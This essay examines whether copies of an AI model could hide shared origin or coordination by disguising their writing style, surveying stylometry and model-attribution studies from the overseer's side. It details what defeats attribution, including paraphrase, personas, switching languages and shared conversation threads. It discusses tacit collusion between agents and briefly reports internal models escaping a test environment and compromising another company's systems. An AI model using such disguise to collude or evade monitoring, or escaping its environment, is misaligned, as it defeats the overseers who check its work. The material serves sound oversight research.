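# Can copies of an AI model hide coordination by disguising their writing style?

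## What could be hidden, and what an overseer can see

A large language model produces text by calculating with billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run many copies of the model at once on many machines. Each running copy, or instance, has the same weights but its own instructions and its own context (the conversation so far, the documents it is working with and the results of tools it has called). An instance that can also act, for example by sending emails or running code, is an agent, and thousands of agents can run on the same model at once. Some of those agents may review each other's work or bargain with each other while an overseer (a person, organisation or system) checks what they write and do. Writing style can reveal who wrote a text, but authors can change their style, so an overseer who relies on text has reason to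 ask what a change of style could hide.

What counts as one instance is partly a matter of convention. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) ties an instance to a context window (the stretch of text a model can take in at once) and the user who opened it, roughly one chat session, and counts even a regenerated answer as a new instance. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a lab may copy only the weights, add the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), or carry over the agent's entire conversation. Copies that share a conversation begin with the same information and plans, while those that share only weights begin with the same abilities and habits but no information about each other. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which captors run many parallel instances of a prisoner named Chanda to get more code out of him. Each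 has his skills, temperament and values, but none is aware of the rest.

There are ordinary reasons for running so many copies. A company with ten thousand customers online needs ten thousand conversations at once. Large tasks can also be split among copies. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of the company's programming tool in which one session leads and others work as teammates, each with its own context window. Anthropic recommends it for work such as reviewing code from several angles or testing competing explanations of a bug, but advises using a single session for step-by-step tasks because every teammate adds to the computing cost. The teammates run on the leader's model unless a user or a setting names another, and they send each other messages through files on the user's disk. Copies of one model therefore already coordinate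 routinely and openly when someone asks them to.

### Shared origin, messages and coordination

An overseer might miss shared origin, messages, or coordination, and each can occur without the others. Two texts have a shared origin if the same model wrote both. A message is information that one agent passes to another, and a hidden signal is a message inside text that looks ordinary. Agents coordinate when they choose their actions jointly, whether or not they exchange messages.

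A shop might run two copies of a model as customer-service agents, one handling a late parcel and the other a refund. Both might apologise in the same phrase and close with the same offer of further help. An overseer could easily see their shared origin, but would find no coordination, because the copies have no contact with each other.

Suppose a hotel's booking agent and a travel agency's agent run on different companies' models and write nothing alike. The hotel's agent uses a particular sign-off to tell the travel agency's agent that the hotel would accept a lower price. A message has then passed between agents with no common origin, even if the travel agency's agent does nothing with it.

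Finally, suppose two agents set prices for petrol stations across the road from each other. One writes curt reports to its owner and the other writes chatty ones. Each has learned to follow the other's price rises and never to undercut, so they coordinate without communicating. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) calls this tacit collusion, as opposed to explicit collusion, which involves meetings or agreements. It cites simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs came to charge prices above the competitive level. The programs had not been told to collude, had no channel for talking, and wrote no prose whose style they could disguise.

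Collusion is coordination that serves the agents' own aims against the aims of the people they work for, or that the agents hide from those people. Anthropic's coding teams, for example, coordinate without colluding.

Disguising writing style can directly hide only one of the three, shared origin. The petrol prices stay the same however the agents word their reports. Shared origin still matters to an overseer, mainly because a second copy of the same model is a less independent reviewer than it appears and may well share the author's blind spots. Idowu and colleagues add that agents built on the same underlying model are more likely to settle on the same strategy without any agreement. Shared origin is therefore a reason to look harder for coordination, but only weak evidence that it has happened, since copies of a model would also resemble each other without coordinating.

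### Text, records and internals

How much an overseer can find out depends on its access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through a hypothetical incident in which a financial advice firm's AI assistant, powered by another company's model, starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product over several weeks. Three parties investigate. An outside regulator has only the assistant's inputs and outputs. The firm also has logs, prompts, tool-use records and the system's configuration, but it cannot look inside the model. The model's provider has the weights and can examine the model's internal states as it runs.

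Researchers usually call these levels black-, grey- and white-box access, but not all of them define the terms the same way. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), for example, uses "grey-box" for a partial view of the model's inner workings and puts deployment records under "outside-the-box" access. When discussing disguise, it is clearer to name what the overseer can see: the text alone, the text plus records of who ran what, or the weights and internal states.

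An overseer who has only text must infer from style whether texts share an origin. A member of the public who reads a finished post has even less to go on than the regulator in the example, who can ask the assistant new questions. An overseer with good records can look up which model served which session, and perhaps which session wrote to which. An analyst with the weights can calculate how probable a given text would be as that model's output, or train an activation probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal states as input instead of its text.

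Records and model internals also have gaps. Chan and colleagues point out that a user account separates one user's activity from another's, but does not separate two instances working for the same user. An API token (a key that a program presents when it uses an online service) identifies a user or device at only one service. Anyone can put a false model name in a request. When agents from two companies deal with each other, neither company's log necessarily covers both sides. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that systems rarely save a model's internal activity or the exact context it was given, so both may be gone by the time even the model's owner looks for them.

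Outside bodies have mostly had the least access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, report that most third-party evaluators have tested models through an API, an interface that sends requests to a model and returns its answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) described outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited". *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reported that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access to any closed model.

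Outside evaluators have begun to get more access. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks probing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. In July and August METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped their test environment and compromised another company's systems. Charnock and colleagues record that even then the investigators could not query the model involved. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting evaluators with access like an employee's. But most outsiders still have only text to work with, which is why style matters at all.

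### How stylometry works

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually by counting features of a text. The standard example is the *Federalist* papers, 77 newspaper essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 in support of the United States Constitution. Whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of them remained in dispute. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963) used statistics to try to settle the question. Sentence length did not help, because an earlier count had found averages of 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. Words like "war" were unreliable because their frequency depends on the topic. The best evidence came from function words, the small grammatical words such as "of", "by" and "upon" that a writer needs on any subject. Hamilton wrote "upon" about three times per thousand words,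 and Madison about once in six thousand.

Later researchers have mostly stayed with common words because, as Nerbonne explains in *The Exact Analysis of Text* (2007), they appear often enough to count and writers have little conscious control over them. Programs also count short character sequences, such as every run of four letters, spaces or punctuation marks, which capture spelling, word endings and punctuation. In 2013, analysts used common words and four-character sequences to link *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel published under the name Robert Galbraith, to J. K. Rowling. She then confirmed that she had written it (Wang, *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks*, 2023).

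To turn counts into evidence, Mosteller and Wallace compared how probable a count would be under each author. In their simplified example Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, and an unsigned paper of 2,000 words contains it four times. On the usual model for counts of rare events, the Poisson distribution, the probability of exactly four is 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the paper and 0.0153 if Madison did. The evidence favours Madison by about 10 to 1. The natural logarithm of that ratio, about 2.3, is the log-likelihood ratio. For a word that occurs x times in a paper of w thousand words, where Madison's rate is m and Hamilton's is h, it comes to:

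x · log(m/h) − w · (m − h)

Here that is 4 × 0.69 − 2 × 0.25, or 2.27. Each further "also" adds 0.69 in Madison's favor, while a paper with none scores −0.5, mild evidence for Hamilton. Logarithms are convenient because the evidence from independent words can be added. The ratio measures only the strength of the evidence, so a reader's final odds also depend on their starting odds. Someone who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton would still be at about 100 to 1 after four uses of "also".

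With thirty words, the combined odds favored Madison for all twelve papers, by more than 200 to 1 even in the weakest case. The direction of these odds is more reliable than their exact size. For one essay by Hamilton, the odds changed by a factor of 22,000 depending on whether the calculation used the Poisson distribution or one that lets a writer's habits vary from piece to piece. Words also do not occur independently of each other. Nerbonne credits Mosteller and Wallace with checking how much this affected their results, and notes that many later users of the method have not done so.

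The *Federalist* problem is one of attribution, the task of deciding which of several candidates wrote a text. Verification is the task of deciding whether two texts, or two sets of texts, have the same author, and it does not need a complete list of candidates. Verification is more natural for an overseer watching two agents, who would want to know whether one model wrote both agents' texts.

Attribution accuracy means little without the chance level, the score that guessing would get. Wang cites accuracies above 90% with 50 candidate authors, where chance is 2%, and above 20% with 100,000 candidates, where chance is 0.001%. The second result is arguably more impressive because it exceeds chance by a much larger factor.

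The key measure in verification is the false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases that a test flags. A hundred agents make 4,950 pairs, so a test with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 50 pairs even if every pair were innocent. What counts as innocent depends on what the test is for. A test of shared origin should flag the shop's two customer-service copies, but a test of coordination should not.

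Researchers often sum up a test in one number, the AUROC, which is the chance that a random true case scores above a random innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Suppose two true cases score 0.8 and 0.4, and two innocent ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The true case scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. A test with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms in practice, because the AUROC averages over every possible threshold and an overseer has to pick one.

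### Disguise and its origins in privacy

Stylistic disguise, or obfuscation, is rewriting a text to make its author harder to identify without changing its meaning. Impersonation is rewriting meant to make an analyst attribute the text to a specific other person. Wang notes that researchers also call this "framing".

Research on disguising writing style began with concern for people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Wang reports that in 2000 Rao and Rohatgi took 68 internet users who had each posted at least 5,000 words, removed explicit identifying details, and split each person's writing in half. When they compared the halves by the frequencies of common words, 40 of the 68 pairs were each other's closest match. This suggested that a pseudonym gave whistleblowers and activists little protection. Work on countermeasures began around 2006, and in 2012 Brennan and colleagues named the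 field adversarial stylometry.

Wang uses the example of a mobile-game company, Machine Zone, that sued the anonymous author of a scathing review on the employer-rating site Glassdoor. An appeal court let the site keep the author's identity secret, but the company could have compared the review with its staff's emails and reports. Wang simulated this with 17 stand-in authors. A simple classifier that counted function words ranked the true author first and gave them a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.06 by chance. After an automatic rewrite, it ranked the same author third.

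In this literature, the analyst is the "adversary" and disguise is the defence. With AI agents, the analyst is the overseer and mostly deserves the sympathy, because it is hard to see what claim to anonymity an agent has against the people it works for. Its users may have such a claim, which is a reason to handle logs carefully.

The technical problem also changes, becoming easier in one way and harder in another. A stylometrist needs several thousand words from each human suspect and has to use whatever writing exists, while an overseer who can query a model can generate any amount of reference text on the right topic and in the right genre. But people find their writing habits hard to drop, and a model can easily take on another voice on request in every text it writes. Only measurement can settle how much of the old voice survives, and Wang's survey doesn't help because it excludes text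 from language models.

Copies are also harder to tell apart than human suspects because they share any habit that comes from the weights, and such a habit can at best identify the model. Any difference between the copies' writing comes from their instructions and context, or from chance in the sampling of words. Stylometry also assumes a single author whose text nobody has heavily edited. An agent's report may include a person's draft, passages from a web page and another agent's corrections, so an overseer may have to work out which words are the agent's own before measuring anything.

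## How a text reveals which model wrote it

To attribute texts to language models, researchers send the same prompts to several models and label each answer with the model that wrote it. They convert each answer into a list of numbers, called features, and train a classifier, a program that predicts the most probable author from those features. Then they test the classifier on answers to prompts not used in training.

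Every model should answer the same prompts, and the prompts used to test the classifier should differ from those used to train it. If one model answered questions about cooking and another answered questions about law, the classifier could score well by recognizing the topic alone. If answers to the same prompt appeared in both training and testing, it could partly succeed by matching their content.

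*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) followed this procedure with eight models, each from a different family. A family is the set of models that a developer releases under one name, such as Claude or Llama. The eight were Llama-4 Maverick, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. Each answered 799 prompts, most of them open-ended requests for advice, explanations or stories. The researchers split the prompts into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated until every group had served as the test. Each round therefore used about 640 training answers per model. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

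### Turning a text into numbers

The study compared four kinds of feature. The crudest kind consists of 25 counts that describe layout: the length of the answer, the number of headings and bullet points, how often each punctuation mark appears, and how much the text repeats itself.

Grammar and vocabulary statistics are closest to what Mosteller and Wallace used on the *Federalist* papers. These statistics include the share of function words, the average word length and the share of the vocabulary that occurs only once. Modarres and colleagues also labelled every word with its part of speech and counted short sequences of these labels, such as an adjective followed by a noun.

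Exact words and character sequences are cruder but far more numerous. The program counts single words, pairs of adjacent words and runs of three to five characters, and keeps up to 10,000 of them. It gives more weight to words that appear in few texts than to words that appear in nearly all of them.

The fourth kind is the embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that a separate model calculates from the whole text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, but the embedding must also pick up some style, because removing a text's layout and punctuation leaves its meaning almost intact yet makes it noticeably harder to tell from the embedding which model wrote the text.

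For the classifier itself, Modarres and colleagues mainly used logistic regression, which gives each candidate model a score:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Here the x's are the text's features, and the w's are weights that training sets separately for each candidate. The text is attributed to the candidate with the highest score. The difference between two candidates' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds between them, so a difference of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1. When every candidate has the same number of training texts, this difference estimates the same quantity as Mosteller and Wallace's log-likelihood ratio. The main difference from their method is that training fits all the weights together, which helps avoid counting two words that usually occur together as separate evidence.

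### Where the fingerprint comes from

One way to locate a model's fingerprint is to destroy part of the text and measure how accurately a classifier can still identify the model. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* with five chat models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. A neural network trained on 10,000 answers from each model identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, where chance is 20%.

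Without punctuation and formatting, accuracy was still 95.1%. When the researchers also shuffled the words of each answer into random order, it was 88.9%. Shuffling the letters brought it down to 39.1%. Most of the fingerprint therefore lies in which words a model uses and how often, and fairly little of it depends on how the words fit together. Some of the telling words are conspicuous. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly" and "overall", and Claude often wrote "according to" and "based on". But the models also differed in plainer words, with Claude using "the", "and" and "of" much less than the rest. (These particular habits belong to the 2024 versions, and nobody should expect to find them in the current ones.)

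Other parts of the text also help identify the model. When Sun and colleagues replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only the headings, lists and bold type, the classifier was still right 73.1% of the time. With only the first token of an answer (a word or part of a word), it was right about half the time. When another model had summarised each answer in a paragraph, accuracy was 58.1%. A summary keeps little of the original phrasing, so much of the remaining accuracy probably reflects the content of each model's answers.

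The obvious cause of the differences between models is training data, and *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) reports clear signs of it. The study compared six public models that had not yet been trained as assistants. The features that best distinguished them included leftovers from web pages, such as "Category" and "Tags", and fragments of Chinese characters in a model trained on a lot of Chinese text.

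They then trained their own models to see what would remain once the data was identical. Three models of different sizes, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens, could still be told apart 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. Next they held the size constant at a billion weights and varied one setting at a time:

- With three different learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights), accuracy was 49.4%.
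- With three random seeds, which set both the starting weights and the order of the training data, it was 46.1%.
- With the order fixed and only the starting weights different, it was 39.9%.

Two models with the same design and the same data can have different fingerprints because they were trained on the data in a different order. The effect is weak. Suzuki and colleagues needed a million sample texts from each model to train these classifiers, which still misidentified the model more often than not. The differences between the models also shrank as their training was extended to a trillion tokens. Fingerprints from chance in training are interesting in principle, but the large differences between commercial models must come mostly from data, design and the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

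Fingerprints can also pass from one model to another, since developers often train models on text that other models wrote. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also trained two copies of a Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell those copies apart 98.9% of the time.

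All of these causes act on the weights, so instances of one model share the whole fingerprint, including the effects of data order. The random choice of each word still makes their texts differ, but it leaves almost no identifiable pattern of its own. Sun and colleagues had one Llama model answer under different settings for this random choice, and a classifier trying to tell two settings apart was right 50% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. However, Modarres and colleagues point out that when a model is accessed over the internet, the measured fingerprint may come partly from the software around it rather than from the weights.

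### What is left after cleaning and paraphrase

The eight-model study then tested how much of the fingerprint survives when the text changes. To remove surface cues, the researchers deleted up to 15 words from each end of an answer, along with headings, lists, other formatting, punctuation and emoji, and put the rest in lower case. Separately, they had another model, GPT-4o mini, paraphrase each answer throughout while keeping every fact, the tone and roughly the same length. They also applied both treatments in sequence. The table gives the percentage of texts that the classifier attributed correctly.

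| Version of the text | Layout | Grammar and vocabulary | Exact words | Embedding | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 52.4 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| Surface cues removed | 25.6 | 49.6 | 67.8 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| Fully paraphrased | 48.1 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 71.9 |
| Paraphrased, then surface cues removed | 23.1 | 41.8 | 53.9 | 41.9 | 55.9 |

On unchanged text, adding the other three kinds of feature to exact words raises accuracy by little more than a point. They help more after a paraphrase, which replaces many of the words but leaves much of the layout alone (GPT-4o mini was told to keep the organisation of paragraphs and lists). This is also why the two treatments together lower accuracy more than either alone. Even after both, the right author is identified more than four times as often as by chance.

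For a fifth measurement, Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers to each prompt and subtracted that average from each answer's embedding. This removes what the answers have in common and leaves what is distinctive about each model. Accuracy rose to 83.8% on unchanged text and 59.4% on the doubly altered text. The researchers treat this only as a diagnostic, because it requires the other models' answers to the same prompt, which an analyst with a stray document would not have. An overseer who knows what an agent was asked to do could probably get similar answers by giving the candidate models the same request.

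Sun and colleagues found that paraphrasing reduced accuracy much less, to 91.4%. Their classifier was stronger, had over fifteen times as many training texts per model, and chose among five candidates instead of eight, so the result doesn't mean that fingerprints have faded since 2024. They also trained the classifier on paraphrased answers, so the figure measures how much identifying information was left in the text. A classifier trained only on unaltered answers could do worse.

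The rewriting model in both studies also had no instruction to make the author hard to identify. Rewriting meant to mislead an attributor is a harder test.

How much do these percentages help an overseer who wants to know whether two agents run on the same model? One simple approach is to attribute one text from each agent and see whether the answers match. Suppose the classifier is right 81.4% of the time and its mistakes fall evenly on the other seven models. Two texts from one model would then get the same label about 67% of the time, and two texts from different models about 5% of the time. A match favours shared origin by about 14 to 1. At 55.9% accuracy, the corresponding figures are 34% and 9%, and a match favours shared origin by less than 4 to 1. So heavy alteration turns fairly strong evidence from a pair of texts into weak evidence, without reducing it to nothing. Real mistakes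 do not fall evenly, since some models resemble each other more than others, which makes a false match more likely for those models than the calculation suggests. (More texts would of course help.)

### Where attribution gets hard

The eight models in the main experiment come from different families. Modarres and colleagues also compared four models from one family, Llama, in pairs. Using the combined features identified the correct model between 61% and 72% of the time, against 50% by chance. The hardest pair to tell apart was the 8-billion- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1. Models from different generations were often easier to tell apart than models of different sizes from the same generation.

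In other families, the similarity between models varies a lot. GPT-4.1 and its "mini" version were separable 79% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 94% for two releases of Mistral Small.

To find the limit, the researchers made models that differed by controlled amounts. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model and a Qwen model of the same size further on mathematics problems, which produced a small set of changes to the weights. They then added only a fraction of the changes back:

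weights = original weights + α × change

The experiment used seven values of α from 0.05 to 1. Fully adapted models were distinguishable from the originals, and more so as α grew. Neighbouring steps were harder to tell apart. Exact words separated one step from the next 51.5% of the time on average for Llama, barely better than chance, and 56.5% for Qwen.

Confusing two lightly adapted versions of one model may not matter to an overseer who is checking whether a reviewer is independent of the author it reviews. Two such versions are nearly as bad as two copies for that purpose, so treating them as the same model is a useful error. The confusion matters more if someone needs to know exactly which version was running.

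The type of task makes a bigger difference. On one set of 200 prompts, the researchers tested the classifier only on prompts it had not been trained on. It was right for 95% of answers that argued a case or gave advice, 88% of creative writing and 85% of explanations. It was right for only 36% of rewrites of a supplied passage and 39% of texts that combined supplied notes. In these two tasks, the prompt supplies most of the content and many of the words, so the model's writing habits have less effect on the text.

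Some models seemed to remain recognisable even in the note-combining task. The classifier correctly identified all of Claude Haiku's texts and 90% of Llama-4 Maverick's, but only 15% of GPT-4.1's. The high figures may be partly an artefact, because a classifier that labels ambiguous texts "Claude" or "Llama" will identify most of the texts by those two models but also mislabel many of the others.

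This seriously limits the monitoring of agents, because much of what they write is constrained in this way. They summarise documents, fill in reports, edit each other's drafts and restate tool results. The 81.4% comes mostly from open-ended requests, so it probably overstates what a classifier would achieve on an agent's working messages.

Messages between agents can also be short. Modarres and colleagues tested answers of at least 400 words, giving the classifier only 50 words of the doubly altered text. It was right about 22% of the time when the words came from the beginning or the middle and 27% when they came from the end, compared with about 50% for the full answers. A single short message that someone has paraphrased and cleaned is therefore very poor evidence of which model wrote it.

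### Other languages

Fingerprints are not peculiar to English. When the same eight models answered translated prompts, attribution with all four kinds of feature was right 86.4% of the time in Persian and 83.6% in Chinese, slightly better than in English. La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, worked with news articles in 18 languages by seven older models and by human journalists. The best methods, trained on all the languages together, scored about 0.93 on a measure called macro-F1. (F1 combines how many of an author's texts a method finds with how often it is right when it names that author. Macro-F1 is the average over authors, and 1 is perfect.)

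Identifying the model is much harder when a classifier is trained in one language and tested in another. Modarres and colleagues had to stop using exact words as features because they hardly carry over between scripts, and their classifier averaged only 33% across the six directions between English, Persian and Chinese. La Cava and colleagues also found poor transfer between dissimilar language families and scripts.

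Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGhostBench*, got far better results with a neural network already trained on many languages. They had five models write 928 books in six languages. After further training on the Italian books, the network scored 0.98 on the Spanish ones and 0.81 on the Chinese ones. Results depended heavily on the training language, and training on the Russian books gave an average of only 0.41 on the other languages. Methods that count words or characters scored close to zero in most of these cross-language tests. The books average about 59,000 words, and the network classifies each one by averaging over many short passages, so there is no reason to expect scores this high on a single message.

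Switching languages is a fairly effective way to hide which model wrote a text if the overseer has reference texts in only one language. But an overseer who can query the candidate models can collect reference texts in the new language.

### When the true author is not on the list

All the accuracies so far were measured with the true author among the candidates, which researchers call a closed set. A closed-set classifier has no label for any other author, so it always picks one of its candidates. When the true author is not among them, the classifier's confidence score is little help in spotting the error.

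A classifier's confidence measures how much better one candidate model fits a text than the others do, not whether that model fits the text well. Suppose a text's log-probability is −900 under model A and −940 under model B. The difference is 40, so the classifier reports near certainty that A wrote the text. But if A's own texts of that length typically score around −700, the text fits A badly and B even worse, and probably neither model wrote it.

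Sun and colleagues left one model at a time out of the classifier's training data, then tested the classifier on that model's texts. With Grok left out, it attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. With DeepSeek left out, it attributed 76% of DeepSeek's answers to Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of synthetic text. Because the errors were concentrated on one model each time, collecting more of Grok's texts would only have made the wrong attribution look better supported.

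A classifier trained to recognize a model family can become less accurate when the developer releases a new version. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the oldest of four versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, then tested whether they could identify the model family that wrote texts of about 90 to 220 words. The classifier that used Sun and colleagues' method was right 99.6% of the time on the versions it was trained on. Its accuracy fell to 72% on later versions, and to 65% when the kind of text was also new.

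Ko and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, held up better. It starts from one open model and trains a small add-on for each family to help the model predict that family's text. To attribute a text, it compares how probable each token is under each add-on, much as Mosteller and Wallace compared rates of "upon". It also caps the influence of any single token, so that a few unusual words cannot decide the result. ATLAS scored 99.7% on familiar versions, 84.3% on later ones and 74.3% when the kind of text changed too. The last condition is the most like actual use, and about a quarter of the attributions in it were wrong. The cap alone added four to five percentage points to accuracy on later versions, which suggests that a model's most striking words are among the first things to change in an update.

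Ko and colleagues also tested ATLAS on texts from models outside the families it could choose from, which in this experiment were GPT, Claude and Gemini. It attributed 94% of MiniMax-M2.7's texts and about 85% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and GLM 5.2 to Claude, and 91% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. These models may have been trained on Claude's or GPT's output. The method did identify the right source model for all six models whose developers had openly trained them on another model's text. But it must always choose a source, and a resemblance to Claude could have other causes, such as similar training data.

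ATLAS also checks whether a text came from a model that isn't among the candidates. If none of the add-ons predicts the text better than the plain open model does, it rejects all the candidates. This worked moderately well for two older models, Falcon3 and Granite 3.0, with rejection rates of 68% and 75%. The check failed for the seven recent models from MiniMax, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, rejecting at most 0.4% of texts, although these widely used models are the ones an overseer would be most likely to encounter.

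A more common remedy is to set a confidence threshold and answer "none of these" whenever the classifier's confidence falls below it. A higher threshold catches more texts by unknown authors but also rejects more texts by the candidates. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on books by ten models, leaving out one model at a time, and found that the scores of existing methods dropped by up to 70% for unseen authors, even with plenty of training data.

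More training data can even lower a method's score on unseen authors. When Greco and colleagues trained their neural network on more English books, it reached a perfect score on known authors, but its score on unseen ones fell from 0.49 to 0.33. They suggest that it had become overconfident. A method using simple counts of words and characters scored above 0.94 on unseen authors in five of the six languages. This is encouraging, but the method again needed whole books, and it scored only 0.50 on unseen authors in English when there were few training books.

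A closed list of models is reasonable when one company runs all the agents on its own system, because it knows which models it has deployed. When agents from different companies meet, there may be no complete list. A Kimi agent and a Claude agent could then both be classified as "Claude", and an overseer would wrongly infer that they share a model. Two Kimi agents could also both be classified as "Claude", in which case the overseer would correctly infer that they share a model but misidentify it.

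## What copies share under different personas, and whether they recognise each other

A language model uses its weights and context to calculate a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it picks a token at random according to those probabilities. Two copies of a model with the same weights, context and settings therefore draw their texts from the same distribution. The texts will usually differ, as two rolls of a die usually do, but analysing them cannot show which copy wrote which.

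The log-likelihood ratio makes this exact. For a text t and copies A and B, it is:

log p(t | weights, context of A) − log p(t | weights, context of B)

If the contexts are identical, the two terms are equal and the ratio is 0 for every text, however long. Any evidence therefore comes from differences between the contexts. For example, a copy told to be brief writes shorter answers, and a copy that has opened a particular file may mention it. Even copies that start with identical contexts soon have different ones, because each copy's own words become part of what it reads next.

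An overseer can link texts to one model only through features that stay the same when the context changes, and can tell copies of that model apart only through features that the context adds.

Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, used the fact that identical copies of a model are interchangeable to test whether a company reselling access to one AI model has secretly substituted a cheaper one. The auditor sends the conversation so far to the genuine model several times, then ranks the reseller's reply among the genuine ones by how typical of the model each looks. An honest reseller's reply is equally likely to take any rank, whatever the scoring method, so with four genuine replies it would come last one time in five. In trials with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the test wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and caught 81% of the substitutions after four turns.

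In practice, copies on different servers often don't have quite the same settings. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, compared 96 online endpoints offering 13 open models, and found that 22 gave measurably different answers from other endpoints for the same model. Four of these resembled some other model more than the advertised one. The other 18 still matched the advertised model best, and differed for reasons such as whether the model reasoned before answering. Even one server can be inconsistent. In a test that Parikh cites, Qwen3 235B gave 80 different completions in 1,000 tries at the setting that always picks the most probable token, because the arithmetic changes slightly with the number of requests a server handles at once. An analyst who finds a difference between two copies may therefore have found a difference between two servers. (If someone has trained one of the copies further,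 the weights differ and the argument no longer applies.)

Differences in context can help an overseer tell copies apart. Parikh describes an earlier method, FLIPS, that prompts models for random sequences of two symbols and measures the biases in their answers. FLIPS counts one model under two system prompts as two instances, and it identified the right instance out of 237 in 96% of cases.

### How a shared conversation affects style

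Two models can be harder to tell apart when one continues a conversation the other began. Tian had one model write the first four turns of a dialogue and another continue it. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote the whole dialogue, a classifier correctly judged that 97% of its replies were not from Claude Sonnet 5.5. When DeepSeek continued a dialogue that Sonnet had begun, the figure fell to 72%. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from Sonnet's developer, it fell from 87% to 54%. The effect was much weaker when GPT-6.1 Sol had written the opening turns.

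Tian traced the effect to imitation of style. Paraphrasing the opening turns removed much of it, and rewriting them in a third model's style made the continuation more like that third model's writing. The effect was still present six turns later. Long conversations also change a model's habits in other ways. When asked for a random digit, Gemma-3-27B answered 3 in 94% of cases in a fresh conversation, but 7 in 77% of cases late in a long one.

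Agents that work together often write in one shared thread. Similar messages in a shared thread are weaker evidence that the same model wrote them than equally similar messages from separate threads. An overseer can also use the remedy in Tian's test, which is to generate the reference texts from the candidate model with the same conversation in its context.

### What a persona changes

One obvious way for copies to differ is in persona, the character or role that instructions give a model. Parikh measured its effect with one-word questions such as "Name a sound". He recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then attributed new answers to the model most likely to have given them. Without a system prompt, this method identified the exact model from 40 answers 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance. Fourteen of the models also answered under two sets of instructions, and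 the table shows how often they were correctly identified.

| Instructions | 20 questions, asked twice | 31 questions, asked twice | 31 questions, asked four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| A helpful assistant | 82 | 89 | 94 |
| Ava, a friendly assistant | 74 | 86 | 91 |

At least half of the loss under the Ava persona also occurs under the generic instructions, so that part comes from having any system prompt. Asking more questions recovers most of the loss. But the Ava persona hardly differs from the default, and the result depends on an overseer being able to question the agent. Parikh also cites work by Chen and colleagues in which an instruction about tone cut detection of cloned models from 0.978 to 0.547 on short structured outputs.

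For longer prose, *LLMpedia* (2026) compares encyclopedia articles that GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B wrote under conservative, left-leaning and scientific-neutral personas. Articles on the same subject by the same model shared only 4% to 17% of their three-word sequences across personas. Vocabulary varied with the persona's politics. On Dutch colonisation, for example, the left-leaning persona used 5.6 more words critical of colonialism per thousand than the conservative one. The frequencies of function words barely changed across personas, with a similarity of 0.96 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. This fits the old stylometric view that function words depend little on what a writer wants to say. It does not show that function words would identify the model, because the comparison includes no articles by different models under the same persona, and any two English texts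 use "the" and "of" in fairly similar proportions.

Given the same personas, Llama kept most of its section headings (an overlap of 0.77 to 0.98), while GPT-5-mini replaced nearly all of them (0.02 to 0.06). An overseer who relied on layout would easily link Llama's personas but miss GPT-5-mini's.

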